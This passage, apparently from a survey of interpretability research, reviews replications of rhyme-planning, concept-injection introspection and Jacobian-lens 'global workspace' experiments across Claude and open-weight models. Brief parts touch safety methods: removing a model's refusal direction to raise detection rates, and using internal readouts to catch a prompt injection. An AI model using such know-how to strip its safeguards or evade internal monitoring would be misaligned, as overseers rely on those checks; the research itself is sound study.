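Éric Jacopin, a researcher at Cosmic AI in France, tried to repeat the Haiku experiment more directly, using CLTs that others had released for small models. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin reported that Haiku's planning site replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Haiku, an intervention on rhyme features worked at only one position.

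A correction in July changed the meaning of this result. The intervention had worked at the last token of the prompt, not at the newline, where further tests showed it did nothing. Jacopin also withdrew readings that had seemed to show active rhyme features, because the code had taken the CLT's input from the wrong place in the model. The first version had concluded that planning was visible only with CLTs, because six other methods had failed to redirect the rhyme. The corrected version limits this conclusion to the six methods tested, since Maar and colleagues had shifted rhymes with simple steering vectors.

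In September, *Planning or Improvisation?* reported a much larger set of tests on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six CLTs. Jacopin divided the Haiku result into three claims:

- the intervention works at only one position;
- that position is the newline before the line;
- features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

Only the second and third claims suggest planning. The first could also be true of a model that improvises, because an intervention just before the final word can influence that word directly.

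In one prompt, the third line of a poem ended in "about" and the fourth was missing only its last word. Jacopin suppressed Gemma 2 2B's features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around". Doing this at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 0.48, while doing it at the newlines had no effect.

Across three cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), Jacopin examined 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature. The injection had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and the effect was always largest when the feature was injected at the last token. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was far smaller, so almost any intervention seems to influence the next word most at that position. Jacopin also checked every CLT feature active at the newlines and found that features promoting the upcoming rhyme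 were no more common there than in the middle of a line.

These prompts left the model only one word to write, so it had almost nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompts at the newline and had the models write the whole last line. Steering at the newline now had a strong but brief effect. In Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word, compared with none without steering. One result was "Around the town, she went about", which starts with the injected word but still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

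The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 without steering to 38 with it, but this count includes lines that just repeated the injected word at the end. Among lines that didn't contain the word, 17 had the new rhyme without steering and none did with it. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but it is sensible because inserting the word shouldn't itself count as changing the plan.

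All these tests depend on having the right features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a word Haiku had written. Jacopin couldn't do this with the available tools and instead searched for features whose output directions matched rhyme words. That search is good at finding features that make a model output a word immediately, but it could easily miss ones that represent a word the model will output later.

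Activation patching avoids this problem. Jacopin made pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for the last word of the third line, which gave each poem a different rhyme, and replaced the newline's activations at every layer in one poem with those from the other. Gemma 2 2B wrote a line with the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance.

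Gemma doesn't rhyme reliably on these prompts. Without patching, it used the poem's own rhyme in only 28% of lines, so even a complete transfer of the plan might have changed only about 350 of the 1,260 lines, though that is still far more than the 11 that changed. The newline activations differed between the two poems, so they held some information about the rhyme, but the model didn't seem to use it.

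Jacopin concludes that the experiment reproduced the "shape" of the Haiku result but "not its mechanism". For both Haiku and the small models, a plot of the intervention's effect against its position is a flat line with one sharp spike. In Haiku, the spike comes several words before the rhyme, at a position where features for the rhyme word are active. In the small models, it comes immediately before the rhyme, where the injected feature directly raises the score of the next word.

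### Steering strength and choice of transcoder

Because no steering strength had been published, Jacopin tried eight strengths on each combination of model and CLT. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and the size of the effect varied far more. The table shows five of the seven combinations, each at its best strength and position.

| Model | CLT features | Best strength | Probability of injected word before | After | Increase |
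|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 in total | 25 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 | About 10 million times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 in total | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 | About 806,000 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | 25 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 33,860 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | 2.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 times |

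The two Qwen3-0.6B rows are the most revealing because they use the same model and target word. Changing the CLT changed the increase by a factor of more than 6,000. Someone who had only the CLT with 20,000 features per layer would have concluded that steering barely works in this model.

The choice of feature mattered as much. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B CLT, Jacopin first injected the top feature for the whole rhyme group, which raised the target word's probability by a factor of only 3.5. The 33,860-fold increase came from a feature that matched the target word more closely. But with a different rhyme, the broader feature worked better.

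The way researchers rank features can also reverse a comparison between types of transcoder. In one test on Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features seemed to have no effect, while features from an ordinary per-layer transcoder worked well. After Jacopin corrected the ranking method, the CLT features raised the target's probability by about 0.9.

Large ratios can also exaggerate an effect when the starting probability is tiny. Even after its probability rose 33,860-fold, the injected word had less than a 1% chance of appearing. Jacopin therefore recommends reporting the probability before and after the intervention, along with any change in the text the model writes.

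With this much variation, the patching result is more convincing evidence about the newline than the steering results, because patching doesn't involve a steering strength, a transcoder or a choice of features.

### Scale, hidden plans or improvisation

*Planning or Improvisation?* considers three explanations for finding no plan at the newline: the models may be too small, they may have a plan that the tools can't detect, or they may improvise.

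Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models tested, so size is an obvious candidate explanation. The best test of it is *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which applied linear probes and activation patching to Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes on activations at the newline generally predicted the rhyme word better than probes at the first token of the second line, and this advantage grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

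Ma and Rui also patched the newline after the first line, replacing its activations with those from a poem with another rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the model then used the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In the early layers, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, but from about layer 30, patching the newline did so instead. Much of this shift depended on five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer, although probes could detect the rhyme there.

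The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose results ranged from 40% to 90%. But the difference between models is clear, and steering vectors gave the same pattern. A probe alone would have suggested that all three large models plan at the newline, although only one of them used the information.

Size therefore can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B but doesn't use the newline in this way, while Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma 2 9B at the newline. A poetry test on Qwen 3.6 27B also failed (see the section on the Jacobian lens). Something about how Google designs or trains Gemma models may matter, but none of these studies isolates the cause.

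The second explanation, a plan that the tools can't detect, is harder to rule out. Patching copies everything at the newline, including information that no CLT feature represents, so it should have revealed a hidden plan there. But Jacopin ran this test only on Gemma 2 2B and left the last word of the third line unchanged. The model could still attend to that word while writing, so the patch would not have affected a plan stored there. The result is good evidence against a plan at the newline in this model, but not against planning altogether.

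Improvisation is the simplest explanation, and the late lookup that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3 directly supports it, but it probably doesn't fully explain how larger models rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the middle of the line also changed more than random sampling would produce. An earlier version of *Planning or Improvisation?* presented improvisation as a finding. After reviewers objected, Jacopin changed the conclusion to say only that the tests had not recovered a newline plan.

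Models below three billion parameters most likely improvise because of their size, knowing which sound to match but choosing the word late. We can infer little about Haiku from this. Results from the two Gemma models make it more plausible that a language model can use the newline to prepare a rhyme. But no published test seems to show an open model reproducing the whole Haiku result, in which features for a specific word are present at the newline and also shape the line leading up to that word.

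Anthropic could learn more by running the patching test on Haiku. The test doesn't depend on what the CLT captures, so Anthropic could apply it to the roughly half of poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned-word features. If patching the newline changed the rhyme in those poems too, the CLT probably missed something. If it didn't, Haiku either produced the rhyme without planning it or stored the plan somewhere other than the newline.

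## Detecting injected concepts: the introspection experiments

Steering, which the poetry experiments used to study a model's writing, can also test whether a model's statements about itself reflect what is happening inside it. A model that says it is thinking about the sea may only be imitating the way people talk. But if researchers first add a vector for "sea" to its activations, they can compare its answer with a known internal state. Researchers call this technique concept injection.

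Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who was also the first author of the Haiku paper, ran this experiment on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Several groups have since run versions of the experiment on open-weight models. Many of those models also say "yes" more often after an injection, and the groups disagree about why.

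### Lindsey's protocol

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For a concept c, the vector at a given layer is

v(c) = a("Tell me about c") − average of a("Tell me about w") over other words w

Here a is the residual stream vector at the last token before the model's reply. The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as the fact that a user wants information. Each trial then had four steps:

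1. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so on half of the trials.
2. On injection trials, the researcher adds α × v(c) to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the trial question to the end of the reply. The number α is the injection strength. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.
3. The prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
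4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the reply.

A reply succeeds only if it is coherent, says yes, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model could have worked out the answer from its own words. For example, after an injection of "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then said it had detected a thought.

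The grading rules are practical stand-ins for the four criteria that Lindsey uses to define introspective awareness:

| Criterion | Requirement | How the experiment tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model describes its internal state correctly | It has to name the injected concept |
| Grounding | The description depends causally on that state | Lindsey compares replies with and without the injection |
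| Internality | The effect doesn't pass through the model's own written words | The model has to report the injection before it mentions the concept |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state | The model has to say whether there is a thought, so an urge to say the word isn't enough |

The experiment tests the fourth criterion only indirectly, as Lindsey acknowledges. Most of the later disagreement is about this criterion.

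### Results in Claude

The best results came from injecting about two-thirds of the way through the network, at a strength of 2 or 4. After "constellations" was injected, Opus 4.1 responded that it detected a thought about constellations, specifically Orion and the Big Dipper. Lindsey warns that these extra details may be invented, since the experiment can verify only the detection and the concept's name.

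Weaker injections often went unnoticed, and stronger ones made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. The 20% figure is the success rate at the best layer and strength tried. Success also depended on the concept, with Opus 4.1 doing best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

None of the nine models reported a thought in 100 control trials. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%. Lindsey also ran several other controls on Opus 4.1:

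- Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer is no didn't make the model say yes more often.
- A changed prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This removed a possible incentive to claim a detection just to mention the concept, and the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.
- Random vectors worked only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials.

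Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best, but among the rest, more capable models weren't reliably better. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusing requests. Some of these often reported injected thoughts when nothing had been injected, although the helpful-only versions of three older models reported them significantly more often after real injections. The base models, which have no assistant training, also had fairly high false-positive rates, and none scored above zero after Lindsey subtracted false positives. This suggests that the later training matters a great deal.

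The results also depend on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the concept.

### Confusion as a rival explanation

A model could pass the test without introspection if the injection made it more likely to say yes and the continued steering then made it name the concept. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions addresses the first step, but it counts how often the answer changes, so it can miss a large effect that leaves the answer the same.

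To see why, let D be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If these are the only possible answers,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

Suppose an injection raises D, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", by 6 for every question. If D starts at −12 for "Is the Earth flat?", P(yes) rises from 0.0006% to 0.25%, and the model still answers no. If D starts at −4 for the question about injected thoughts, P(yes) rises from 2% to 88%. The model now seems to detect the injection, even though the injection raised D equally for both questions.

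Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, found this pattern in Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) and in smaller Qwen and Llama models. As the injection became stronger, D rose similarly for the detection question and for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Godet attributes the rise to confusion, which reduces the model's confidence in any "no" answer, and adds that the result has no bearing on larger models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the two kinds of question at 40 combinations of layer and strength, and also concludes that yes-or-no detection is unreliable evidence in small models. It notes that a much larger model such as Claude Opus 4 may not have the problem.

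Another researcher ran a broader comparison on 14 open-weight models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The researcher calculated how much an injection raised D for the detection question and subtracted how much it raised D for factual questions. The average difference was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16, but the models varied widely. Qwen-1.7B scored 4.1, as expected if the model could introspect, and Qwen-32B scored −2.8.

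Two further tests favoured the confusion account. In one, the prompt asked about a particular concept, and the researcher injected either that concept or an unrelated one. If a model could identify the injected concept, the matching one should have produced more yes answers, but no model showed a significant difference. In the other, the researcher reversed the questions, asking for instance whether the Earth is round, or whether the trial was a control. Results for individual models were mixed, but across all the questions injection tended to move D towards zero, whether it started positive or negative, so injection seems to make models less certain in general.

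A researcher who worked on *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a different open-model study, replied that the 14-model experiment left the steering on while the models answered, so the vector could influence the answer directly. The *Latent Introspection* team switches it off before asking the question. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the result. Lindsey also left the steering on in the Claude experiment, so the 14-model experiment is closer to it in this respect than *Latent Introspection* is.

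A better way to avoid the problem is to ask a question without a yes-or-no answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inject a concept at one of ten positions in the prompt and the model has to say which. Three models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters all did better than the 10% expected from guessing. General confusion wouldn't tell a model where the injection was, so even small models seem to have some usable information about its location. Accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept's name at one of the positions instead of injecting the concept, so the models weren't just picking out an unusual word.

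### Detecting an anomaly without its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the most extensive replication. They used two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50. They varied the layer and strength and counted only coherent replies:

| Result | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
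|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Detection at the worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Correct concept at the best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Correct concept at the worst layer | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

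The models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. They think that when a model names the concept correctly, it is mostly because steering makes the model increasingly likely to talk about that concept.

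The guesses alone are weaker evidence than they seem. The grader counted any closely related concept as correct, so a near miss such as "food" for "hamburger" couldn't appear among the wrong answers. But three other results on Qwen support the same conclusion:

- When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often after injections in the middle and later layers.
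- When they put the concept's name into the conversation beforehand, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

The first result also helps with the dispute over the 14-model comparison, because leaving the steering on seems to inflate the rate of correct naming much more than the rate of detection, at least in Qwen3-235B.

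Lederman and Mahowald also tested for a bias towards answering yes. On plain factual questions, injection mostly lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in both models, the opposite of what general confusion predicts. But they ran this control only with the ten concepts that each model had detected most often. Prompts closer to the original experiment gave less reassuring results. At many layers, a steered model was about as likely to report an injection in *another* model as in itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it could feel its hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to accept odd claims probably explains only part of the effect.

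In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between reports about the model itself and reports about another model as evidence that the model had direct access to its own internal states. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that prompt length could produce the gap.

A system that detects anomalies might still not meet Lindsey's fourth criterion for introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector gets too long. The rule would be accurate, but it wouldn't represent its own state in any interesting sense. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a form of anomaly detection as a possible mechanism.

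To test whether models recognise tampering or just react to anything unusual, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without anyone editing its activations. A model that could recognise tampering should report it only on the injection trials. Four open-weight models often reported it on gaslight trials as well, even when the instructions explained the difference. This supports the view that they react to anything unusual. It also shows that a low false-positive rate on ordinary control trials doesn't guarantee a low rate on unusual ones.

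### Removing the injection before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model for programming. They injected a concept vector into the middle third of the network while the model read the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through the information the model had stored about those earlier tokens.

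The team measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling replies, so it could detect effects too small to change the answer. With a plain description of the experiment, the probability averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the team added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer might access its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

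Other results make it doubtful that the document taught the model how to introspect. When the question vaguely asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates on injection and control trials) was 68% without any document. Adding meaningless filler text raised it to 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The wording clearly affects accuracy, but no single explanation seems to fit all these models.

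The researchers also used the logit lens to see which answer was favoured at each layer. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the signal for "yes" was strongest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply before the output. A model can therefore contain information about an injection even when it answers "no".

In a separate test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Mutual information measures how much its choice reveals about the right answer, from 0 bits if it reveals nothing to 3.17 bits if the model always identifies the concept. The score was 0.61 bits with the plain description and 1.05 bits with the document. The model identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

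This shows that the content of an injection can survive after the steering stops, which is hard to explain as generic noise. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that the effect can last without the model recognising it. If the vector leaves traces of "programming" in the conversation, the model may simply favour that item on the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

Their controls don't completely rule out confusion either. Injection barely affected answers to questions with obvious answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions that often mislead people, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several prompt conditions, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the question about injected thoughts.

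### A circuit that gates the report

Some of the suppression may come from training that teaches a model to say no. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible. They ran most of their experiments on Gemma3-27B and supporting tests on Qwen3-235B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They didn't test Claude, although two Anthropic researchers, Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, advised the project.

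The team injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers. At a strength of 4, the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials, with no false positives. Using the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, the researchers traced the reports to a mechanism with two stages:

1. Soon after the injection, a very large number of "evidence carrier" features become more active. Some respond to particular concepts and others to many different injections.
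2. These features suppress later "gate" features, which normally promote the answer "no". With the gates suppressed, the model can say yes.

When the researchers reset the strongest gate features to their values from a run without injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a run without injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. These interventions are good evidence that the gates help determine the answer. Copying the gate values alone gave a lower detection rate than a real injection, so other components must contribute too.

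Macar and colleagues argue that the injections don't just push the model in a single "yes" direction. If they did, whenever the vector A − B produced a "yes", B − A would push the model away from "yes". For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both vectors produced a detection 23.3% of the time. But this doesn't rule out general confusion, since a push in either direction could disrupt the model's usual "no". It would help to test whether the same gates also switch off for unrelated questions.

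The researchers also examined when the ability appears in training. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of training. The first version to distinguish the two cases had undergone direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Training only on the preferred replies didn't have the same effect. These results agree with Lindsey's finding that base Claude models fail the test.

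Current models may also be able to report more than they do. The team removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. At a strength of 2, detection then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which Gemma also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Training a single vector that stayed on all the time also raised detection of concepts not used in training by 75 percentage points, without adding false positives. A model's failure on the standard prompt is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

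### The null result on Llama 3.1 405B

In another replication, an independent researcher used the same Llama model as Lederman and Mahowald but reached a very different conclusion. The researcher chose it as the closest open-weight match for Claude Opus, whose size Anthropic doesn't disclose. The replication had no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 controls. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability to detect injected concepts comes from Anthropic's particular training, perhaps combined with scale.

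The 400 trials covered two concepts, "love" and all-capitals text, at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt. Each combination therefore had 20 trials. If the true success rate at the best combination was p, the chance that n independent trials there would all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True success rate | Chance that 20 trials all fail | Chance that 40 trials all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
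| 10% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 82% | 67% |

A success rate like Claude's is therefore very unlikely for these concepts at any of the tested settings, but a rate of 5% is much harder to exclude. Combining all 400 trials overstates the evidence, because most of them used strengths that were too low or too high. Llama's text was coherent but didn't include the concept at lower strengths, and it became nonsense that named the concept at higher ones. A finer search around the crossover also found no successes.

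The calculation also assumes that every concept has the same chance of success. If a model always detected a fifth of all concepts and never detected the rest, its average rate would be 20%, but two random concepts would both fail 64% of the time, however many trials the researcher ran. Real models lie between these extremes. In Gemma, detection ranged from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees". "Love" and all-capitals had both worked for Claude, but they may not be good choices for Llama.

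The choice of layer may matter even more. The main test used layer 84 of 126 because two-thirds depth had worked best in Claude, and smaller tests covered layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found that detection in this model was best at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through, and lowest at layer 70, and that only 0.7% of coherent replies at layer 80 named the concept correctly. The null result is roughly what their study would predict for the later layers, so the two replications don't really conflict.

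The researcher also used quantised weights, which store each number less precisely so the model fits on fewer chips. This may have disturbed the activations enough to hide a small effect. Lederman and Mahowald's grading was more lenient than Lindsey's, so their 12.9% at layer 30 doesn't show that Llama would pass the original test. Repeating the strict test at layer 30 with Lindsey's 50 concepts would be much more informative.

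For now, the null result shows that copying the relative depth used for Claude isn't enough to reproduce Lindsey's success rate in a very large model with assistant training. It doesn't show that Llama can't detect injections, and it gives little reason to attribute Claude's result to Anthropic's training in particular. Different prompts can also reverse a null result. Singh and colleagues couldn't reproduce detection in Qwen2.5-72B with their setup. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 55% balanced accuracy from the same model with a plain description, and at least 79% when they added any of their documents.

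### The controls that need Claude

The open-model studies make it plausible that Opus 4 and 4.1 detect some kind of anomaly. They can't establish whether those models also recognise the injected concept, because the results depend heavily on the model and its training. Claude could be an exception even if every open model failed. Its 20% success rate could also come from a bias towards answering yes combined with steering, even if an open model passed every control.

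The most direct test would be to ask Opus about one concept while injecting another, as in the 14-model comparison. If Opus answered yes equally often whether or not the injected concept matched the one in the question, its detection probably wouldn't depend on content. Anthropic could also publish how much each injection shifts the logits for "yes" and "no" on both the detection question and unrelated questions. Lindsey reports only how often the answers changed, which can't rule out a hidden shift like the one Godet found. Gaslight trials would test whether Opus can distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt.

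Except for the gaslight trials when run alone, all of these experiments require altering Claude's activations, which outsiders can't do. Singh and colleagues say this is why they couldn't replicate Lindsey's experiment directly. Anthropic could start by rerunning the original trials with the steering switched off before the question. If Opus still reported injections but stopped naming the concepts, it would resemble Qwen3-235B, and much of its 20% success rate would depend on steering during the reply.

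## The Jacobian lens and the claim of a shared workspace

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a list of words that the activation disposes the model to say. It reads what is already in the activations, unlike concept injection, which tests whether a model can report something researchers have put there. Anthropic published the lens in July 2026 with a much bigger claim, that Claude keeps a small set of concepts in something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think explains conscious access in people. By the time the paper came out, outsiders had repeated parts of the work on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Others soon tried the lens on models small enough to run on one desktop computer.

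### From an activation to a list of words

The logit lens relies on a middle layer storing a concept in the same direction as the last layer does. When the directions differ, as they often do, the readout from earlier layers is mostly noise.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with derivatives. Suppose someone nudges the residual stream vector h at layer ℓ and token position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of how strongly each entry of the final vector responds to each entry of the earlier one. The J-lens uses its average over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

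J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the model's usual normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a vector into token scores:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Sorting the scores gives the list of words. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens.

For example, suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, and the last layer maps the first to "the" and the second to "spider". A middle layer represents the idea of a spider as (3, 0). The logit lens gives "the" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0. Suppose also that each unit in the first dimension becomes, on average, 0.2 units in the first and 0.9 in the second by the last layer. The Jacobian lens multiplies (3, 0) by J_ℓ to get (0.6, 2.7), so "spider" scores higher.

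The averaging matters because an activation can affect the output in ways specific to one prompt. In a question about legs, nudging the activation towards "spider" makes "8" more likely. That effect mostly disappears when averaged over a thousand unrelated passages, whereas the tendency to say "spider" should survive. The result is still an approximation, because J_ℓ describes the effect of small changes and the lens applies it to the whole activation. The lens can also only name concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary.

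Neuronpedia shows a J-lens readout from a Qwen model that was asked "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top entry in the readout is "spiders", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues used a similar prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then changed what they had read. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to it. To swap two concepts, they compute

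c = V⁺h, then h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the vectors for "spider" and "ant". Multiplying an activation by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 2 units of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant" would then have 0.1 of "spider" and 2 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After this swap, Sonnet's answer changed from "8" to "6".

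Because there are more J-lens vectors (one per token) than dimensions, many different combinations of them can describe the same activation. The J-space therefore includes only combinations of a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. An activation's J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

### What Anthropic claimed for Claude

The paper makes all five kinds of claim from the first section:

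| Kind of claim | Claim about Claude | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The J-lens finds concepts that the model computes on the way to an answer | For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout from Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers |
| Existence | The J-space can hold concepts unrelated to the text being written | "Orange" appears while Sonnet 4.5 copies a sentence about a painting, under instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits |
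| Mechanism | Reports and flexible reasoning depend on the J-space, and routine processing doesn't | Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes what Sonnet says about a passage but not the language in which it continues it |
| Rate | Swapping an unspoken intermediate step changes the answer to match | This worked on 54% of two-step questions in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Usefulness | Readouts can help safety auditors | The lens shows Sonnet internally flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection |

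The mechanism claim needs the most support, and the best evidence for it comes from 90 two-step questions. For each unspoken intermediate answer, such as China, the team built a vector without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same thing in different ways. They split this vector into a J-space part, with 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the model's answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When the team swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space content at its original value, the answer changed in 6% of trials.

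The language experiment suggests that a swap's effects are selective. After the swap from Spanish to French, Sonnet called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted in the middle. The experiment used only eight passages, though the pattern was nearly the same in all of them.

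Another test bears on the dispute about introspection. The researchers injected a J-lens vector only while Sonnet read the user's message, and wrote the start of Sonnet's reply, a claim to have detected a thought. Sonnet named the injected concept in most trials. The injection had stopped before the reply, so it couldn't simply have made the word more likely as Sonnet wrote. The test doesn't show whether Sonnet can detect an injected thought, though, because the researchers wrote that claim themselves.

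The likeness to a global workspace is an interpretation of all these results. In the neuroscientific theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, see close parallels with the J-space. Their commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), lists reportability, limited capacity and the use of one representation for many tasks.

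They also list differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace in a sudden all-or-nothing "ignition", and the paper's later analyses only partly support a similar effect in the model. The J-space seems to hold about 25 tokens at once, though many overlap and may amount to about six distinct ideas, while human working memory holds three or four items. Recurrent activity sustains the brain's workspace, and a transformer's single pass through its layers has no close counterpart to that activity. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the J-space shares only some of the workspace architecture, and they take no position on subjective experience. A replication can check the functional properties on which the analogy rests, but it can't settle how good the analogy is.

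### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, received an advance draft because Anthropic had invited a public review. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two scholars in the MATS research programme, Nanda fitted a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and reported the results in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026):

| Test | What it looks for | Result in Qwen |
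|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | English words as intermediate steps on non-English prompts | Held, for both reading and swapping |
| Typo | The intended word at a misspelled one | Held |
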